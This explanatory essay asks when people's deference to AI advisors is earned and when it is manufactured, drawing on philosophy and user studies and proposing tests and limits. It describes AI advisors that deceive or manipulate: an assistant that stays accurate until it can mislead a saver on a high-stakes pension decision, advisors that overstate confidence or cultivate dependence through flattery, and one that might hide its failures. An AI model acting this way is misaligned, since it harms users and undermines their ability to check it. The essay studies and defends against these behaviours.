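1. A frightened patient takes the right drug because her doctor's warmth wins her over.
2. People wrongly ignore a good advisor, so it overstates its confidence until they follow it as often as they should.
3. An investment assistant is accurate for a year in order to mislead the saver once.
4. An advisor is accurate, but its users have lost the skills they would need to check it.
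5. Patients follow a good advisor at the right rate only because its name resembles a famous hospital's.

| Case | Match | Sensitivity | Route | Openness | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm doctor | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Overstated confidence | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Accurate for a year | Yes, until the end | Yes, but too late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users can't check | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
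| Right rate by luck | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Every case meets the Match criterion, at least for a time, so Match can't separate earned credibility from the other cases. It shows only whether people currently benefit from their reliance.

The warm doctor's patient recovers and would probably thank him if she learned what had persuaded her. But in the table's version of the case, his warmth convinced her, and the same warmth from a bad doctor would have got her to take the wrong drug. The verdict changes if she already had good reason to trust him and his warmth only calmed the fear that was stopping her. In that case, she would have refused a doctor whose competence she doubted, however warm he was. To tell which version is true, we would need to know how she responds to warm doctors with poor records.

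In that case, and in those of overstated confidence and luck, the deference is neither earned nor manufactured. It isn't earned because it doesn't rest on the advisor's reliability, and by definition it isn't manufactured because it doesn't exceed what that reliability supports. If the warm doctor stopped keeping up with research, the patient's deference would become manufactured, although neither his manner nor her behaviour had changed. Unearned deference therefore deserves attention even while it does no harm.

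The investment assistant fails only the Endorsement criterion, and only if the saver learns why it was accurate, which she is unlikely to do in time. A stricter version of Route would help her more. Jacovi and colleagues say that an evaluation deserves trust only if its cases match the cases where the user will later rely on the system, and only if a system that can't keep the contract would fail it. A year of questions about savings accounts meets neither condition as evidence about pensions. Her trust in the assistant's routine answers was well founded, but she had no comparable grounds for trusting it on a decision with much more at stake.

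### Overstating confidence for people's own good

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested something close to the second case in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their answer. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, standing in for an AI model. Participants knew that it was right about 80 percent of the time, but they didn't find out whether it was right on individual questions.

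In the first stage, 246 people changed their response after about half the advice they saw. The researchers used these responses to model how people react to advice, then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would most improve people's final answers in that model. The method changed only how confident the advice appeared, never which answer it favoured. The best display greatly overstated the advice's confidence, even when the advice only slightly favoured one answer.

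New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British sample that did only the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher when confidence was exaggerated. The gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead people, and they don't recommend using it in practice. The advice was generally better than the participants' own judgement, and nobody used it for long enough to learn to discount it.

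*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that an overconfident AI system led people to accept more wrong advice, while an underconfident one led them to reject advice that would have helped. Both effects worsened the decisions that people and system reached together.

Both results are possible because exaggeration affects everyone who sees it. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the user who overrides the advisor at random would make 8 more good decisions if he always deferred, while the user who checks would make 8 fewer. If exaggeration made both kinds of user always defer, it would help overall only if more than half of users had been overriding at random. A developer would have to know what share of users wrongly ignore the advice, and that share could change as they gained experience.

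Exaggeration also fails Endorsement because it works only on people who don't know about it. Suppose an advisor is right 85 percent of the time but claims 95 percent because people ignore it when it claims 85. Once they learn this, they will read 95 as 85 and ignore it again. The advisor's record could persuade the same people, even after they learned that the developer had shown it to them for that purpose.

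Vodrahalli and colleagues' method only partly meets the sensitivity criterion. The confidence it displays still rises and falls with the advisor's real confidence, so people follow the advisor less when it is less confident. They would not follow it less if its accuracy fell but its confidence stayed the same.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Users who can no longer check an advisor can do little except accept its verdict whole or reject it. Philosophers disagree about whether people who do have reasons of their own should ever accept an expert's verdict whole.

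Political philosophy offers an argument for when deference is justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defends his service conception of authority, which he had developed to explain how one person could be justified in submitting to another's will. On this account, someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than working things out yourself would. The directive then pre-empts your own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them.

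Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends this to belief. If a patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing her doctor than by working it out herself, the doctor's belief should replace her other reasons on that question. Her reason for accepting it doesn't depend on what the doctor concludes, so she would have had the same reason to accept a recommendation of surgery instead of physiotherapy. A second justification, which resembles Endorsement, is that the patient may judge that a belief taken from the doctor is more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she forms alone. Zagzebski also counts satellite navigation systems as authorities of this kind.

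The main support for pre-emption is an argument from track records. Suppose, as before, that a patient answers about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and her advisor, this time a doctor, about 90 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the doctor will be right on about 27 of those. A patient who always sides with the doctor is right 90 percent of the time. If she compromises by siding with herself in a random fifth of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to 86 percent.

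Keren accepts that authorities give people pre-emptive reasons, but in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) he argues that Zagzebski's account ignores differences between belief and action. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, while a believer can also suspend judgement. Someone who disagrees with an expert might therefore sometimes do best to withhold belief, which avoids the worst outcome. Zagzebski replies that the expert can also judge a question inconclusive, so a person will still do better by withholding belief when the expert does. She allows that someone who fears error more than they value truth may reasonably withhold more often.

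Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that even if you would do better by treating someone as an authority, that is the wrong kind of reason to think they have authority over you. This objection is serious for a theory of government but matters less for an AI advisor, because few people think a patient owes an AI obedience.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether AI systems that outperform human experts should replace their users' reasons. He argues that they should not, because three familiar objections to pre-emption apply to AI with extra force:

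- Experts can miss something that a layperson knows. An AI system's success may lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- People may be unable to recognize that they are trusting a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict the standards of their field, while AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.
- People who give up their own reasons need something to replace them. Many AI systems return a verdict without reasons that users can follow.

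The objection about signs of failure is weaker for chat assistants because they express doubt and give reasons, though these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lange thinks an AI system's output should be one reason among others. In practice, he proposes that users defer unless the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

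This rule is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests, since a user who finds none of the four conditions defers. The practical disagreement is over the exceptions, and whether they help depends on how well people recognize them. Suppose an AI advisor is right on 90 of a patient's 100 medical decisions. In ten of the 100, she has information that the advisor lacks, such as a past reaction to a drug, and she would be right on 9 while the advisor is right on only 4. On the other 90, she would be right 70 percent of the time. If she relies on herself in exactly those ten cases and defers in the rest, she makes 95 good decisions. If she also relies on herself in twenty other cases because she wrongly believes she has special knowledge, she makes about 90, the same as if she had always deferred.

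Lange's rule would not have protected the saver whose assistant had a conflict of interest. Before the pension question there was no evidence of bias, and she had no special knowledge, so only a second authority could have warned her. Lange also lists freedom from social and economic pressures among the attractions of AI authorities, but that freedom is doubtful for a system whose training reward depends on people accepting its advice.

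On users who can no longer check the advice, he argues that his rule gives experts a reason to stay engaged, because they have to watch for the exceptions. This may motivate experts to keep their skills, but it doesn't help people who have already lost them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that human control requires both the power to override a system and the ability to tell when to do so. A patient can always decline the clinic's advice, but this protects her very little if she can't tell when she should.

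The same paper describes a "trust trap", which may have contributed to its model's results. An assistant closely aligned with its user earns trust, the user consults it more, and its growing influence then holds them to the preferences it learned earlier. Its advice might match what the user used to want so well that neither of them notices that the user's values would otherwise have changed.

### Whether manufacturing deference requires intention

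The investment assistant in the hard cases misleads the saver on purpose, but an advisor could produce the same deference without planning to. Oberman gives an example in which the policy that gets the most approval cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A developer might make sessions one round longer without intending to make anyone dependent.

Some definitions of manipulation would exclude such a case. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one from Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. In their own definition of manipulative output, El-Sayed and colleagues leave out intention and consider how the output is likely to affect people.

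Carroll and colleagues see drawbacks both to including intention in the definition and to leaving it out. If it is included, someone has to measure it, and researchers don't agree how. Ashton, one of Carroll's coauthors, has proposed that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Training on approval can easily supply the alternatives and the benefit. To establish foresight, researchers would need access to what the model represents about its users, which they often can't get.

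A definition of manipulation that leaves out intention may cover accidents. A model that tries out many kinds of reply during training might produce a manipulative one once and never again. Calling that model manipulative seems too harsh, even if its reward would have favoured the reply.

Training history provides a middle option between the two. Suppose a flattering habit became common because it made users more compliant, and would not have spread otherwise. Then the habit is not an accident, and there is no need to establish what the model foresaw. This approach suits manufactured deference because the patient is in the same position whether the advisor planned its praise or training happened to favour it.

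Intention still matters for predicting what an advisor will do next. Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' proposal that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If praise stopped making a patient comply, an advisor that praised her out of habit would continue, while an advisor that used praise for that purpose would try something else.

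It also matters for blame, although people other than the advisor can be at fault. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that an AI system can have an incentive to manipulate because of how its designer built it. Intention is harder to identify when the system acts independently of its designer, and the paper raises foreseeable harm, the standard used in negligence, as an alternative. A developer who rewards an advisor for accepted recommendations over a two-year relationship could reasonably foresee that training would favour deference. The draft of the EU's AI Act quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues moved partly towards this standard by covering "purposefully manipulative" techniques that had either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour.

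### The combination that survives

A workable standard combines Sensitivity, Openness and the stricter version of Route. A person's deference on a particular kind of decision is earned when it rests on evidence that covers such decisions, it would fall if the advisor became less reliable, and the advisor doesn't hinder the checking needed to detect that change. Where the advisor could gain by misleading people, the evidence must cover its motives as well as its competence.

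By this standard, the saver's deference to the investment assistant was earned for savings accounts but not for pensions. The lucky patients' deference is unearned, and so is the deference of people who follow an advisor because it overstates its confidence. The patient's deference to the warm doctor is earned only if the patient would have refused to defer to a doctor she had reason to doubt.

Users who can no longer check an advisor can still meet the standard if someone else checks it on their behalf. A hospital might compare the advisor's recommendations with patients' recoveries every month and suspend it when its results worsen. Patients' reliance would then depend on the advisor's accuracy, even if no patient could judge a single recommendation. Jacovi and colleagues accept an expert's opinion as a source of warranted trust, but point out that this depends on whether the expert is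 trustworthy. The same questions then arise about the auditor, who may be easier to examine than the advisor but may have been chosen by the company that sells the advisor.

Match and Endorsement remain useful for other purposes. Match shows whether people are worse off because of how much they currently rely on an advisor. A new advisor that deserves more trust than it gets can fail Match without having done anything wrong. Endorsement can help decide whether a non-evidential influence such as warmth is acceptable, as long as the influence hasn't also shaped the person's opinion of that influence.

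The standard doesn't specify how quickly reliance must fall after an advisor gets worse. A month's delay may be tolerable for advice on exercise but fatal for advice on heart drugs. The standard also doesn't specify how much evidence about motives is enough, and an advisor that is waiting to exploit trust until the stakes are high enough will pass any test with lower stakes. Zagzebski has no immediate answer to the related question of whether a person who follows an authority, but might easily not have done so, has really acted on its authority. Many people's trust in an advisor is probably like this, because it depends on which advisor they met first.

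Some decisions may also be unsuitable for deference even when an advisor has earned it. Raz's account of authority, discussed in *The Service Conception*, excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. An advisor might predict more accurately than a couple whether they will be happier apart. That would give them a reason to listen, but they could still reasonably want to decide for themselves.

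## Testing an advisor and limiting the incentive

The back-pain clinic's patients are justified in deferring to its advisor only if a drop in its accuracy would lead them to follow its advice less. If the advisor's accuracy has stayed the same, the clinic's records can't show whether this would happen. Records that show only how often patients follow the advice also combine compliance that helps patients with compliance that harms them.

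### Counting right and wrong advice separately

A useful test measures how often people follow an advisor's right advice and, separately, how often they follow its wrong advice, because two people can follow an advisor equally often while only one of them avoids its mistakes. It also helps to know what they would have done alone. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people answer each question before seeing an AI system's answer. In the cases where the two answers differed, they measured over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that people rejected.

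In one experiment, medical doctors diagnosed simulated patients and reported their trust in the AI system after each case. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher. Counting only how often the doctors switched diagnoses would have hidden both problems.

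This method can underestimate deference, because people who have already committed to an answer have done some of the thinking that deference lets them skip. A patient who normally asks the advisor before forming an opinion may look more independent in such a test than she is at home.

### A trial that varies accuracy and style

A clinic could test sensitivity directly by changing the advisor's accuracy. In an invented trial, participants decide on old cases whose answers the researchers know, so bad advice harms nobody. One version of the advisor is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent. Each version comes in a plain style, which gives the recommendation and the reasons for it, and a warm style, which adds reassurance and praise for the participant's judgement. The researchers assign people to the four combinations at random and let them see enough results to learn how good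 their advisor is. They then record what people do with the next 100 recommendations:

| Accuracy | Style | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Plain | 82 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 85% | 89 |
| 90% | Warm | 82 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 88% | 86 |
| 60% | Plain | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 55% | 75 |
| 60% | Warm | 50 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 80% | 60 |

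When the advisor's accuracy falls by 30 points, people follow its recommendations 30 points less often if its style is plain, but only 8 points less often if its style is warm. A trial that tested only the accurate advisor would have found a 3-point difference between the styles, which researchers might have dismissed. With the less accurate advisor, warmth persuades people to accept 5 more right recommendations and 20 more wrong ones. They end up with 60 good decisions, the same number as if they had followed every recommendation.

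Someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone, and can't tell which recommendations are wrong, should always follow the better advisor and never the worse one, so the 30-point drop isn't ideal. The important result is the difference between the two drops, because the groups differed only in style. If each participant made one decision, a little over 100 people in each group would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large.

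The result would show that warmth makes people less responsive to accuracy, but not that training made the advisor warm. To test whether training had that effect, the clinic could replace the two styles with messages from the model before and after it was trained on patients' ratings, keeping the recommendations the same. The trial would still last only an afternoon, so it couldn't reproduce a two-year relationship.

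### Planting errors

An organisation can also test the people who already use its advisor. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly putting mistakes into an AI system's advice to see whether users catch them. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff.

They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the user would solve more effectively alone. The planted mistake therefore has to be one the user would normally avoid. A doctor who accepts an error she would have made on her own has not shown over-reliance.

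An investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one example, a patient is short of breath and her second heart sound is widely split. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini typically gives the right diagnosis, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When Hunter and colleagues instructed it to give a false answer as convincingly as possible, it diagnosed a narrowed heart valve and gave a plausible explanation.

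Hunter and colleagues recommend that investigators first decide how serious the mistake should be and how to stop the drill before it hurts anyone. Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a training environment. They also recommend checking for harm afterwards and explaining the exercise to users, who might otherwise become too suspicious of good advice or turn to unmonitored AI tools. The paper reports no trial of this proposal.

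A single drill is weak evidence about how well a person catches errors. A user who catches half of all errors will pass one drill half the time, but will pass five in a row only 3 percent of the time. A person who fails a drill can also be checking a reasonable amount. A doctor who checks one recommendation in five because the advisor is rarely wrong may be using her time well, even though she will miss most planted errors.

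Drills also raise the error rate that users face. If the advisor is wrong in two of 100 cases and the clinic plants three more errors, its staff face five. They are then right to check more often, but that much checking may be excessive once the drills stop. Some researchers instead study errors that arise naturally. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), members of the public used a language model on ten clinical scenarios.

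A drill measures how closely users check the advisor's work, but it doesn't show why they miss errors. Clinic staff, for example, may miss errors because the advisor has flattered them or because they are tired. The clinic could learn more by giving two groups of staff different versions of the advisor for several months and then running the same drills on both.

### Varying feedback and memory

Researchers can also show some users the results of past advice and withhold them from others. When Jones and colleagues did this, people relied more on an accurate advisor than on an inaccurate one only if they saw the results.

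A clinic could apply this design to an advisor already in use by showing a random half of its patients how often the advice has worked. If those patients then follow the advice less, they were probably deferring to the advisor more than its record justified. The test wouldn't show why, because they may have overestimated the advisor before they ever used it.

Another design gives the same advisor memory of its users in one group but not in the other. Cultivating deference benefits the advisor only if it gains from that deference in later rounds. An advisor that cultivates deference strategically should therefore behave differently when it expects the relationship to last, while one that flatters out of habit should flatter both groups equally.

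Memory also improves honest advice, since an advisor that remembers a failed treatment won't recommend it again. A difference that appears after ten consultations could come from better advice rather than an attempt to win trust. The opening message is a cleaner test because the advisor has no memory of the patient yet. If researchers tell the advisor that it will see one patient thirty times and another only once, and its opening message flatters the returning patient more, the difference must come from what it was told about the future.

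The advisor's behavior near the end of a relationship provides a second check. In the main example from Oberman's model of cultivation, with a discount factor of 0.95, a cultivating message needs at least 15 later rounds to make up for what the advisor gives up by sending it. An advisor that knows the session's length therefore does best by never cultivating in the last 15 rounds. Flattery that continued to the last message would suggest that the advisor flatters out of habit or is rewarded for immediate approval.

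If the advisor behaves the same in both groups, it may still have learned to cultivate deference. Training on long conversations could have made flattery automatic, or the advisor may not apply what it is told about the relationship to its own behavior. A difference between the groups would be good evidence that the expected length of the relationship affects what the advisor writes. It would be weaker evidence of a plan, because the advisor may have learned from human writing that people greet a regular client more warmly than a stranger.

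### An advisor that waits for higher stakes

The hardest advisor to catch is one that, like the saver's conflicted investment assistant, answers every routine question correctly and then gives bad advice about her pension. The trial of accuracy and style can't show when an advisor would choose to be wrong, because the researchers set its accuracy. A planted error tests how carefully the saver checks advice, but it doesn't reveal the assistant's motives. Feedback on the routine questions would show her a perfect record.

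The memory design might expose it. If each consultation were its last with a customer, the assistant would gain by cheating at once, even on a savings account. So if it answered routine questions worse in one-off consultations than in continuing ones, that would be a strong warning sign. But the test works only if the assistant believes the consultation is a one-off and doesn't expect the developer to punish it for cheating.

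A more direct test is to stage major decisions whose right answers the researchers know. One pension question could be enough if the assistant treated it as real. Suppose it mistakes a staged question for a real one only one time in ten. If those mistakes were independent, 20 staged questions would have an 88 percent chance of catching it. They might not be, because the same clue could reveal that all 20 are staged. The test would also miss an assistant that was waiting for a bigger decision.

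### Advice without a checkable answer

All of these tests need someone who knows which recommendations are right. Often nobody does, for instance when a manager asks a language model which of two suppliers to choose. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (September 2026), Vardi and Sedoc propose judging such a recommendation by how well it holds up when the question changes. They call the range of circumstances in which a recommendation remains supported its epistemic warrant.

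Since nobody can observe warrant directly, they estimate it from the model's answers. For a patient who asks whether physiotherapy or surgery is better for chronic back pain, the method would work like this:

1. Ask the same question ten more times.
2. Reword it without changing the decision, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking which is worse.
3. Narrow it, for example to patients over 70.
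4. Widen it or move it to a related case, such as chronic neck pain.

The recommendation has no warrant if the model's preference changes in either of the first two steps. It has conditional warrant if the preference first changes when the question becomes narrower, basic warrant if the preference changes only when the question becomes wider, and strong warrant if the preference never changes. Another language model writes the variations, including eight narrower questions and eight wider ones.

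The method is strict because a single reversal fails a step. A model that chooses physiotherapy 95 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of changing its answer at least once in ten repetitions. Vardi and Sedoc don't consider this a defect in the model, since inconsistent answers may mean the options are nearly equal.

They tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave recommendations with no warrant on 25 of them, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so on 81. They also compared six models with the categories that specialists had set or confirmed for another 40 questions. The exact category matched on 30 to 60 percent of the questions, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the average category rose clearly in the order the specialists expected.

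The method can reveal uncertainty that a model doesn't report. Two models were asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Both claimed 100 percent confidence, but both changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed only 45 percent confidence in its answer about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but gave the same answer in every variation.

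Vardi and Sedoc also found that people agreed more on questions where the models' recommendations had stronger warrant. The correlations were between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models, but only 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. This only partly supports the method, because agreement isn't the same as being right. For example, people split about 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

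The most useful result for a patient may be conditional warrant. If the recommendation changes for people over 70, she knows to consider her age before accepting it. This makes the advice easier to scrutinize, which is the purpose of the openness criterion.

The test is much less informative about whether the model deserves trust. Testing a limited set of variations can only overstate the support for a recommendation, because researchers may miss the variation that would have changed the answer. A consistently wrong model can also earn the top category. Vardi and Sedoc suggest checking in advance whether almost all of a model's recommendations fall into the same category. This would catch a model that sticks to its answers on almost every question, but not one with a narrow bias. An assistant that always favoured its owner's pension fund could recommend it however the question was worded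 and whatever kind of saver asked, and the test would still class the recommendation as having strong warrant.

### Caps on reliance and memory resets

These tests can reveal a problem, but they don't remove the incentive for an advisor that gains from deference. Oberman analyses two ways to limit that gain by changing how people use the advisor. The analysis is theoretical, and its numbers come from the same simple example as before.

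Oberman measures a person's loss by comparing what they could have achieved alone at the start with what they can achieve now. The loss includes the harm that past advice has done to their situation and the control they have given up, meaning how much worse they could do from now on if the advisor turned against them. Any actual help from the advisor reduces the total.

A cap holds reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. The clinic could approximate a cap by hiding the advisor's recommendation in a random seven cases out of ten, so patients could follow it at most 30 percent of the time, which limits how much control they can lose. If each round is worth at most 1 to the person and γ is the discount factor, a cap of *k* keeps this part of the loss below *k*/(1 − γ)².

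At a discount factor of 0.95, that guarantee is informative only for caps below 5 percent. The whole relationship is worth at most 20, but with a 30 percent cap the formula limits the loss only to 120. The formula covers the worst case, in which one bad choice can affect every later round. In Oberman's main example, each choice affects only its own round, so a 30 percent cap limits the loss to 6 out of 20.

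The cap also leaves the incentive to cultivate in place unless it is too tight to allow even one cultivating message. In the example, the most profitable policy under a 30 percent cap is to cultivate for 35 rounds, until reliance is just below the limit, compared with 64 rounds without a cap.

A reset returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, and a short enough session removes the incentive completely. Cultivation is profitable only if the session has more rounds than

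1 + ln *R* / ln γ,

where *R* is the level of reliance at which cultivation would stop in an endless relationship. In the example, *R* is 0.474 and γ is 0.95, so the threshold is 15.6 rounds. The best policy never cultivates in 15-round sessions and does in 16-round ones.

The threshold falls there because, in this example, the first cultivating message produces a net gain only if the weights on later rounds sum to more than 10. They sum to 9.73 in a 15-round session and 10.20 in a 16-round session. With 16 rounds, the message gains only about 0.002 points on a session total of about 11, which training would probably never detect. The incentive therefore grows gradually above the threshold, although the best policy changes abruptly there.

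The right session length depends on quantities that a developer is unlikely to know. If each cultivating message built reliance ten times as fast, only sessions of one or two rounds would remove the incentive. At the original speed, a developer who didn't know the discount factor could remove the incentive for any value below 1 by limiting sessions to 11 rounds.

A reset in the model also resets the patient's trust, but deleting an assistant's memory does not. The patient still remembers the advisor and may begin the next session as trusting as she ended the last one. Oberman acknowledges that a reset doesn't limit the influence an advisor has over someone who starts out trusting it or whom it wins over within a session. If the patient's trust does carry over, the developer must also avoid rewarding the advisor's behavior in one session for what happens in the next. Otherwise the advisor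 can still gain later from trust it builds now, even if it has forgotten her.

Neither remedy undoes harm the advisor has already caused. A reset doesn't help a patient who has had an unnecessary operation. In another of Oberman's examples, a person starts in a good situation and can never leave the bad one after entering it. If reliance is capped at 5 percent and the advisor always steers towards the bad situation, the person has a 64 percent chance of being there after 20 rounds. Oberman therefore argues for installing such limits when the advisor is first deployed.

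Both limits also reduce useful help. If following the advice raises the chance of recovery from 50 to 70 percent and seven in ten patients would follow it, 64 percent recover. Capping the share who follow it at three in ten lowers that to 56 percent. With frequent resets, a patient has to explain at every visit that she has already tried physiotherapy.

People may also lose the skills they no longer use, and Oberman notes that neither remedy prevents this. A reset can make a driver stop following directions automatically, but it can't teach the driver the roads. Caps have another weakness because the people who enforce them may use the same systems. A clinic manager who has come to rely on the advisor may see little reason to keep hiding its recommendations.

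### Adapting to the user's trust

A uniform limit restricts people who trust the advisor too little as well as those who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that instead gives people reasons to accept its advice when their trust is low and reasons to doubt it when their trust is high.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. A simulated assistant recommended an answer and stated its confidence. One version stated its confidence accurately and was right 71 percent of the time. Another, used only for the science questions, was overconfident and was right 64 percent of the time. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

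When a participant's trust was below 5, the assistant added a short argument for its recommendation. Where people initially disagreed with the assistant, this reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19 percent, depending on the task and the assistant. Giving the argument every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse.

When trust was above 8, the assistant instead gave one or two reasons its recommendation might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. Combining both methods worked best overall. Making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, even with no new information.

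One other method neither improved decisions nor reduced inappropriate reliance. When trust was low, the assistant displayed a message for ten seconds that it was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. If this had worked, it would have been a small case of manufactured deference, because the message offered a sign of effort instead of evidence.

The experiments also included a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each of two groups. The table shows how often people relied on it wrongly or decided correctly when their trust was very low or very high:

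| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Trust-adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice refused when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions at either extreme | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are substantial improvements, though the groups were small and people still accepted more than 40 percent of the wrong advice when their trust was high. The method also requires information that most advisors lack. Participants reported their trust after every problem and learned the answer immediately. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of decisions and results, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported. None of their ways of estimating trust worked well for identifying the moments of very high or very low trust when the assistant should step in.

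High trust isn't always a mistake. An assistant that is much more accurate than its users may talk them out of good advice if it adds doubts whenever their trust exceeds 8. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual reliability instead of using a fixed threshold.

They also warn that others could use the same knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them. Acceptance reward makes this more than a remote possibility, because arguments that win over a distrustful user raise the advisor's score and reasons for doubt lower it. Training a trust-adaptive assistant on acceptance would therefore favour keeping the persuasive arguments and dropping the reasons for doubt. Under full-outcome reward, both could raise the score, because both can improve decisions.

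### Showing people how the advice turned out

Feedback to users can also limit the incentive, because if people can see when advice fails, an advisor has to be accurate to keep their deference. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support giving feedback but also show a risk, because feedback on a perfect record made people easier to mislead on the next question.

One patient sees too few results to judge the advice, but the clinic can combine results from many patients. If the recovery rate among those who follow the advice fell from 70 to 60 percent, the drop would be twice its standard error after about 100 recorded results. The clinic would still learn of the drop at least six months late.

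Patients who reject the advice may be healthier or more stubborn than those who accept it, so simply comparing the two groups could make the advisor look better or worse than it is. Someone other than the advisor should prepare the record, because an advisor that people already trust has an incentive to present its failures as bad luck or leave them out.

When results arrive too late or depend heavily on luck, a developer could instead score the decision by asking independent experts whether it was sound given what the person knew at the time.

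Pooled feedback can help even against an advisor that waits for higher stakes, if the record separates major decisions from minor ones. The saver's assistant could mislead her once because she had never seen it answer a pension question. If it advises 200 savers, about 20 of them will have a major question at their next consultation, and the rest would learn from their losses. But savers may take years to discover that a pension recommendation was bad, and by then most of the 200 could have followed bad advice too.
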